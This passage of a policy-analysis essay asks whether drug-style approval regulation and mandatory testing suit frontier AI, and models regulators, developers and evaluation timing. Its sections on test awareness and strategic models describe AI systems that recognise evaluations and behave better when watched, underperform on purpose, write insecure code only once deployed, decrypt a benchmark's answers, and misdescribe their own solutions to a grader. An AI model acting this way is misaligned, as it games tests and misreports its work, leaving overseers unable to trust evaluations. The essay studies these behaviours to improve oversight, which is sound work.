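Commercial pressure can shorten testing without anyone hiding a result. In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups days to evaluate its latest models, down from several months. One person who had tested GPT-4, an earlier model, told her that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI attributed the shorter schedule to greater efficiency, including automated tests.

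That explanation could be right, since a short test with a higher κ can be as informative as a long one. But the GPT-4 example is a reason to doubt it, because running familiar tests faster doesn't help testers find a danger they hadn't thought to look for.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, argues that developers recover the cost of training a frontier model in its first few months on the market, so each week of delay threatens their business (summarized in SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*). Ball was about to join OpenAI when he made this argument, though he stressed that the views were his own.

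Some companies have slowed down anyway. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei 2026). It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Anthropic chose these periods itself and could shorten them.

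### The dispute over official testing

Amodei wants legislation to take some of these choices away from developers. He proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Governments could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

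Embedded evaluators would come closer to full transparency than anything in current law, since they could see results as they arrived instead of reading a report at the end. But how much the government learned would still depend on what the evaluators were free to share. METR had unusually good access for its November assessment, and the public still didn't see most of the best evidence. A law could require companies to give regulators the unredacted version of such assessments in confidence, which would also answer Byrne's objection.

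The power to block training would be a kind of approval decision, but it would come much earlier than the one in the running example, before there was a finished model to test. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, according to a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. State reporting duties like California's could then remain in force alongside the federal law.

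David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge has some merit against compulsory audits and long tests, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. It applies less to the proposed waiting period, which would mainly slow the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

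Ball objects to the current American system from the other direction. He accepts that the catastrophic risks are real, but SmarterX reports that he argues a nominally voluntary program has become compulsory and nobody knows what a developer must do to get a model cleared. He wants the government to certify private auditors, who would check whether each company follows its own published safety framework. The audits would cover companies rather than individual models, so they needn't delay each release. But a company could pass by following a weak framework, and the people best qualified to audit it can earn far more working for it.

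In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026), the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to the administration's reported plan not to publish its testing framework. It argues that outsiders would not know which companies the framework covered, who the evaluators were, what criteria they applied or what they found. A clearance would then give the public little reason for confidence, and a refusal could look like political favoritism.

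Londoño accepts that details useful to an attacker should stay secret, but sees no reason to hide the criteria. Publishing the criteria would also address Ball's complaint about timing, because developers could judge when they have enough evidence to stop testing. Otherwise, they must keep testing until an official is satisfied, or release the model and risk an order to withdraw it.

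## Do the theorem's premises hold for AI evaluation?

None of the premises behind Urgun and Whitmeyer's theorem holds exactly for AI evaluation. In most cases the developer still gains nothing by adding noise to its results. But full results are less useful to the regulator, because a developer can publish every result of a test that misses the danger.

The table gives the main effect of each premise failing and the support for that claim. Calculations apply only to the running example, and an analogy alone is not proof.

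| Premise | Fit | Main effect of a failure | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is one yes-or-no fact, and the developer has no private evidence | Poor | Publishing every official test no longer shows all that the developer knows | Calculation |
| The evidence comes from outside, and its errors average out | Poor | The posterior may be too high, or unable to reach 0.9 | Calculation, and a formal model of strategic testing |
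| Every approval is worth the same, and delay costs are convex | Partial | The developer may stop at a different point but, under the clock condition, still has no use for blurring | The theorem's proof |
| The regulator reads everything at no cost or risk | Poor | The regulator depends on summaries, so it matters who writes them | Analogy |
| The developer knows the threshold, and the decision is final | Poor | Testing runs longer, or moves into a limited release | The theorem's proof, and a separate formal model |

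### One yes-or-no fact

A drug regulator approves a molecule, which stays the same after approval. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, ask whether approval regulation, meaning mandatory testing plus a regulator's veto, suits frontier AI. They raise the problem of defining the product. Fine-tuning (further training on new data) and added software can change a model's risks after testing ends, and the company that deploys a model may not be the one that built it. "Safe" therefore describes a model with particular safeguards at a particular time.

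An AI system can also be dangerous in several ways, and with more than two states of the world, stopping can't always replace a designed test. The proof therefore doesn't cover a regulator that treats help with cyberattacks differently from help with bioweapons, and showing that regulator noisy results might help the developer.

A checklist of requirements causes trouble even for a regulator that wants a single verdict. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study a regulator that charges an entry fee and offers licences whose value depends on test results. The regulator wants every provider that breaks the rules to expect a loss and every compliant provider to expect a profit. They prove that this is possible exactly when the failing distributions of evidence form a closed, convex set, known as a credal set. Convexity means that any random mixture of two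 failing models must also fail.

Suppose a service must refuse more than 85% of dangerous requests in each of biology and cybersecurity. One model refuses all the biology requests and 80% of the cybersecurity ones, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A provider that sends each request to one of the two at random refuses 90% of each kind and passes. But the expected value of any licence to this provider is the average of its values to two providers that each use only one of the models. If the regulator has made sure that neither of those providers can profit, the provider that mixes the models can't profit either, although its service meets the requirement.

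The regulator can accept this and exclude some compliant services, or it can use a weighted average of the two scores, which lets a strong result in biology make up for a weak one in cybersecurity. If either danger could be catastrophic, excluding a few compliant services seems the smaller mistake.

### What the developer already knows

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm their products do to others. The theorem largely holds under open disagreement of this kind. Suppose the regulator's prior is 0.5 and the developer's is 0.8. Results that bring the regulator to 0.9 bring the developer to 0.97. If testing costs 0.1 a month, this developer quits when the regulator's posterior falls to 0.11, whereas a developer who shared the regulator's prior would quit at 0.22. The chance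 of approval, calculated from the regulator's prior, rises from 41% to 49%. Blurring the results still doesn't help the developer, at least when every month of testing costs the same, because each side can calculate the other's posterior from its own and the argument about testing time works from any prior.

Private evidence is a bigger problem. Developers may have less of it than outsiders suspect. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that developers don't know what a model can do until they test it, and sometimes not even then. But a developer watches its model during training and may use it internally before any official test, and METR's reviews of Anthropic showed how much internal evidence can stay out of public view.

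Suppose every developer first runs a private test that safe models pass three times in four and unsafe ones once in four. The developer then publishes a complete official record that brings the regulator's probability that the model is safe to 0.9. If the model failed the private test, the probability given all the evidence is only 0.75. Three in ten approved models will have failed the private test, provided developers follow the same official testing plan whatever the private result.

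The regulator is right on average, because the other seven in ten are at 0.96. But if it had seen the private results, it would have refused the weaker ones and gained 0.45 per approved model. Drug regulators have a milder version of this problem. Carpenter and Ezell note that a company can see parts of its late-stage trial records that the regulator can't.

### Who chooses the tests

In the theorem, the developer can't alter the underlying evidence, but in AI evaluation it often designs the tests and decides how hard to look for dangerous abilities. Many evaluations use proxy tasks, such as a simplified break-in in place of a real cyberattack.

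Barnett and Thiergart set out what must be true before failure at such proxy tasks shows that a model lacks dangerous abilities. The evaluators must have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm. Any model that fails the proxy task must also be unable to do the dangerous one. The evaluators must also have drawn out the model's full abilities, a process researchers call elicitation.

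Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, for example by giving evaluators a version of the model without safety training that the public can't get. They see no clear way to justify them for a model acting on its own, which might find routes to harm that no human noticed, or underperform on purpose. They propose that regulators make developers state each assumption and defend it before outside experts, and that development stop if the defence is inadequate. Applying that rule strictly to high-risk systems could halt work at once because, by their account, many of the assumptions have no good justification yet.

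If the regulator knows that elicitation is weak, the weak elicitation only wastes the developer's time, as added noise does. For example, if a half-hearted effort halves the difference between the average scores of safe and unsafe models, the signal-to-noise ratio κ also halves, and reaching the same posteriors takes four times as long.

If the regulator wrongly assumes that the developer tested with full effort, the developer gains. An unsafe model then scores halfway between what the regulator expects of a safe model and what it expects of an unsafe one, so on average its results no longer count against it. If the developer quits when the reported posterior falls to 0.04, 59% of unsafe models reach a posterior of 0.9, compared with 11% when the regulator's assumption is correct. The regulator therefore needs to know how the developer ran the tests, even if the developer publishes every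 result.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test introduces an error that every test shares, so longer testing can't correct it. In November 2026, peralice measured how often Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated by taking a shortcut in one test environment (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). The rate fell from 34% to 7% when peralice added a line to the prompt describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered it only from 57% to 53%.

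These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work. But a regulator that saw only the runs with the extra line would settle on 7%, which is wrong, and seeing more of those runs would make it more confident in that figure.

Many models can tell tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of six models. Every classifier separated test prompts from deployment prompts with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

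It is less clear how much recognition changes behaviour. A talk published by FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes an experiment in which a model's covert behaviour increased when researchers removed passages where it had reasoned that it was in a test, and decreased when they inserted such passages. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being in a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of test awareness was measured.

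Anthropic's figures don't settle the question. The company found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of which way those choices changed, or by how much.

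Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may misbehave because it detects that actions in a simulation have no consequences. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted the benchmark's answers, which would inflate its apparent ability. A regulator therefore can't fix the problem by adjusting every result in the same direction.

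### When a model adapts to the tests

In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) model AI testing as a game in which a company runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests, then uses it 10,000 times only if no test catches it writing insecure code. There is a 50% prior probability that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it gains from writing insecure code in real use. The posteriors below follow from their numbers.

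| A misaligned assistant | Chance of passing all 1,000 tests | Posterior that a passing assistant is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Writes insecure code 1% of the time, whatever the setting | 0.004% | 0.99996 |
| Can't tell tests from real use, and chooses how often to write insecure code | 37% | 0.73 |
| Can always tell tests from real use | 100% | 0.5 |

In the middle row, the assistant's best strategy is to write insecure code about once in 1,000 tasks. More tests wouldn't raise the posterior, because the assistant would misbehave less often and still pass 37% of the time. But they would limit the damage. An assistant that passes 1,000 tests goes on to write about ten pieces of insecure code, compared with about one for an assistant that passes 10,000.

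An assistant that can only sometimes tell testing from real use can be as much of a problem as one that always can. If the assistant is likely to find conclusive proof of real use once the company deploys it, its best plan may be to comply until it finds that proof. Kovařík and colleagues show that in that case the company learns nothing about the assistant from testing, however many tests it runs.

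### A blind spot that testing can't remove

Suppose 12% of unsafe models look exactly like safe ones in every test, either because they recognise the tests or because nobody thought to look for the danger. With a prior of 0.5, 50 models in 100 are safe and 50 are unsafe. Perfect results can rule out only 44 of the unsafe models, leaving six, so the posterior probability that a model is safe cannot exceed 50/56, or 0.893. No amount of such testing can raise it to 0.9, and better tests of the same kind only bring it to that limit sooner.

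In general, if a share $b$ of unsafe models is invisible to the tests, the ceiling is

$$\frac{p_0}{p_0 + (1-p_0)\,b}.$$

With a prior of 0.5, a regulator can tolerate a blind spot of up to one in nine if its threshold is 0.9, but only about 1% if its threshold is 0.99.

A smaller blind spot makes testing slower. The next table is for the case where the regulator knows the blind spot's size and testing costs the developer 0.02 a month.

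| Unsafe models that look safe | Highest possible posterior | Chance of approval | Average testing time | Share of false approvals due to the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 53.5% | 4.6 months | 0% |
| 5% | 0.952 | 53.4% | 5.3 months | 45% |
| 10% | 0.909 | 53.2% | 7.2 months | 90% |
| 12% | 0.893 | 0% | None | None |

In the last row the developer doesn't test, because it can't win approval. The transparency theorem still holds, since blurring the results wouldn't win approval either, but the regulator learns nothing. In the 10% row, more testing after approval would expose very few of the mistakes.

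A regulator that overlooked the 12% blind spot would approve a model whenever the results seemed to justify a 0.9 probability that it was safe. Only 82% of the approved models would be safe, and the regulator would lose 0.46 per model on average. Carpenter and Ezell give an example of a blind spot from finance, where stress tests before the 2008 crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

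A different kind of evidence can raise the ceiling. If a new method exposed half the hidden models, the blind spot would shrink from 12% to 6% and the ceiling would rise to 0.943. Altering a model's internal activity during a test might help. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Hua and colleagues did this to a model they had trained to recognise tests, and it then behaved as it did with real users. A regulator that sees only published scores can't use this method because it requires access to the model's internals. IAPS's policy brief *Evaluation Awareness* recommends meaningful access for independent evaluators, model reasoning that people can read, and stronger safeguards after deployment.

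Researchers don't know how large the blind spot is for any current model, so the 12% is an assumption. A regulator can defend a posterior of 0.9 only if it can defend a figure below one in nine. One outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

### What the developer stands to lose

A developer that can lose money or reputation from an unsafe release no longer values every approval equally. This gives it no new reason to blur its results, because Urgun and Whitmeyer's proof holds for any bounded payoff that depends on the final posterior, and expected liability is such a payoff.

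However, liability can make the developer test longer. Suppose each false approval later costs the developer 2, twice what approval is worth, and testing costs 0.02 a month. The developer now continues testing past 0.9 and stops at about 0.95. Half of all models win approval, and the regulator's average payoff rises from 0 to 0.25 without the regulator promising a stricter standard. If the liability were smaller than the gain from approval, the developer would still profit from unsafe approvals and stop at 0.9 as before.

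Guerreiro and colleagues give two reasons why liability may fall short. A developer that underestimates the risk also underestimates what it will have to pay. In the example above, a developer with a prior of 0.8 has already reached 0.97 when the regulator reaches 0.9. It sees no reason to test further, so the liability adds nothing to the standard. The law may also limit what a company has to pay, and a very large accident could cost more than the company is worth.

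A tax set in advance, based on the harm the regulator expects, would avoid some of these problems. But to set it correctly, the regulator would have to know how optimistic the developer is, and developers could lower the tax by pretending to be pessimistic.

Reputation gives companies a reason to behave well when they expect to return with new products. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug companies earn most from their newest drugs, and that a good reputation with the regulator can make approval faster and more likely. AI developers release new models often, so an AI regulator might have the same influence. This is an analogy, though, and it depends on the regulator having a veto.

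Launch dates threaten the theorem more directly, as the deadline counterexample showed. The cost of delay in that example was still convex, but missing a trade show or product launch may cost the developer a lump sum and nothing more afterwards, which isn't convex.

Losing convexity weakens the theorem less than losing the clock condition. The first step of the proof, which speeds up the policy, requires only that the cost never fall with time. Without convexity, the developer could still publish full results and stop testing at the corresponding times, randomizing if necessary, and do at least as well as under the original policy.

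### Reading the whole record

In the theorem's setting, the regulator needs only the final score and the length of testing, not the whole record, because those two numbers determine the posterior. AI evaluations have no such summary. When peralice skimmed the runs that a grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed to be wrong. Closer reading showed that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed its own solutions, so a hurried reviewer would have overruled a correct grade.

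Reading at that level takes expert staff. US government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell, who find no similar degree of oversight for frontier AI. They add that developers may not document their internal tests in detail, so there may be no full record to hand over.

If reviewing an application lowers the regulator's payoff by 0.1, the application is worth reading only if the average posterior is at least 0.91, so a modest review burden means the developer has to offer only slightly more. But a regulator with too few staff may have to rely on the developer's own summary, which brings back the problems of selective reporting. An outside reviewer with access to the transcripts seems better.

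Circulating some of the record may be dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish their assumptions for public scrutiny, except where this would alert malicious actors to new methods of attack. The theorem requires only that the regulator see the evidence, so disclosing it securely to officials would be enough.

Trade secrets raise a harder problem because they often prevent regulators from observing anything but a system's behaviour, as Singh and colleagues point out. Several proposals they discuss would therefore place the burden of proof on the provider. This protects the regulator when evidence is missing, but it doesn't help if the tests have a blind spot that neither side knows about.

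### Limited release before full approval

A developer that doesn't know the approval standard has a reason to test longer. Suppose it can apply only once and thinks the standard is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.97. Stopping at a posterior of 0.9 would give it only a 50% chance of approval, so it does better to aim for 0.97, whether testing costs 0.02 or 0.1 a month. Blurring the results still doesn't help, because the chance of approval again depends only on the final posterior.

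The theorem also treats approval as final, whereas regulators can first allow release to a few users. Guerreiro and colleagues derive a policy with two stages. If expected harm is low enough, the regulator approves full release at once. Otherwise it limits the number of users for a trial period, then approves wider release or orders a withdrawal, depending on the results.

The size of the trial balances learning against harm. Suppose $n$ people take part out of a population of $N$, and a trial of $K$ people would be certain to reveal useful information. The chance that a smaller trial does so is $(n/K)^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Write $\Lambda$ for the expected benefit per person of being able to release a good product later, divided by the expected net harm per trial user now. The best trial size, up to a maximum of $K$, is

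$$n = K\left(\frac{\alpha \Lambda N}{K}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

For example, let $\alpha$ be one half, $K$ be 1% of the population and $\Lambda$ be 0.01. The best trial then includes 0.25% of the population and has an even chance of revealing something useful. A developer whose optimism doubles its estimate of $\Lambda$ wants a trial four times as large. The regulator can cap the trial at the size it prefers without knowing about this optimism, which is why Guerreiro and colleagues find this policy better than any tax proportional to the number of users.

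In the running example, suppose a release to 5% of users would reveal whether a model is safe. At a prior of 0.5, full approval is worth −4 to the regulator, so the trial is worth 5% of that, or −0.2. Approving the model afterwards only if it proves safe is worth 0.5, for a net gain of 0.3. The regulator prefers the trial to refusal whenever the posterior is above 0.3, so a developer starting at 0.5 wouldn't need to run any tests first. A regulator that wanted to protect the trial's users would have to require tests before the trial.

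Once the trial begins, the regulator decides when it ends, so the developer can no longer persuade by stopping early. Real use may also reveal dangers that tests miss. But the policy works only if harm shows up at small scale and the regulator can reverse the release. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a withdrawn system does no further harm, but a model whose weights anyone can download can keep doing harm after it is withdrawn. A strategic model might also recognise the trial and behave well until the wider release, as in the game of Kovařík and colleagues.

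### Whether drug-style approval fits

Much of the practical advice in the approval literature comes from drug regulation, where regulators look for known risks and measure them in large samples. Companies know how to test for liver damage, for example, and decades of records show how often it occurs and what follows. Frontier AI has no comparable record for catastrophic harm. Carpenter and Ezell warn that nobody may be able to assign probabilities to some AI risks, or even list them all. If so, the running example's prior of 0.5 and threshold of 0.9 are only ways of reasoning about a decision, and the regulator can't check them as it could check a drug's side-effect rate.

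Drug regulators can also observe companies more easily. There are relatively few drug companies, they register each drug before testing it on people, and doctors and insurers notice unapproved products. AI developers can already be observed to some extent, since training a frontier model takes a large data centre that others can detect. But modifying an existing model takes far less computing power, and a developer could move to a country with weaker rules.

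Carpenter and Ezell regard enforcement and the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk as the greatest obstacles to approval regulation for AI, but they don't conclude that it is impossible. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and they suggest that reporting rules and better evaluations could be early steps toward something similar. They also acknowledge that the most severe AI harms might be hard to recover from if they came early, which would leave regulators little chance to learn from them.
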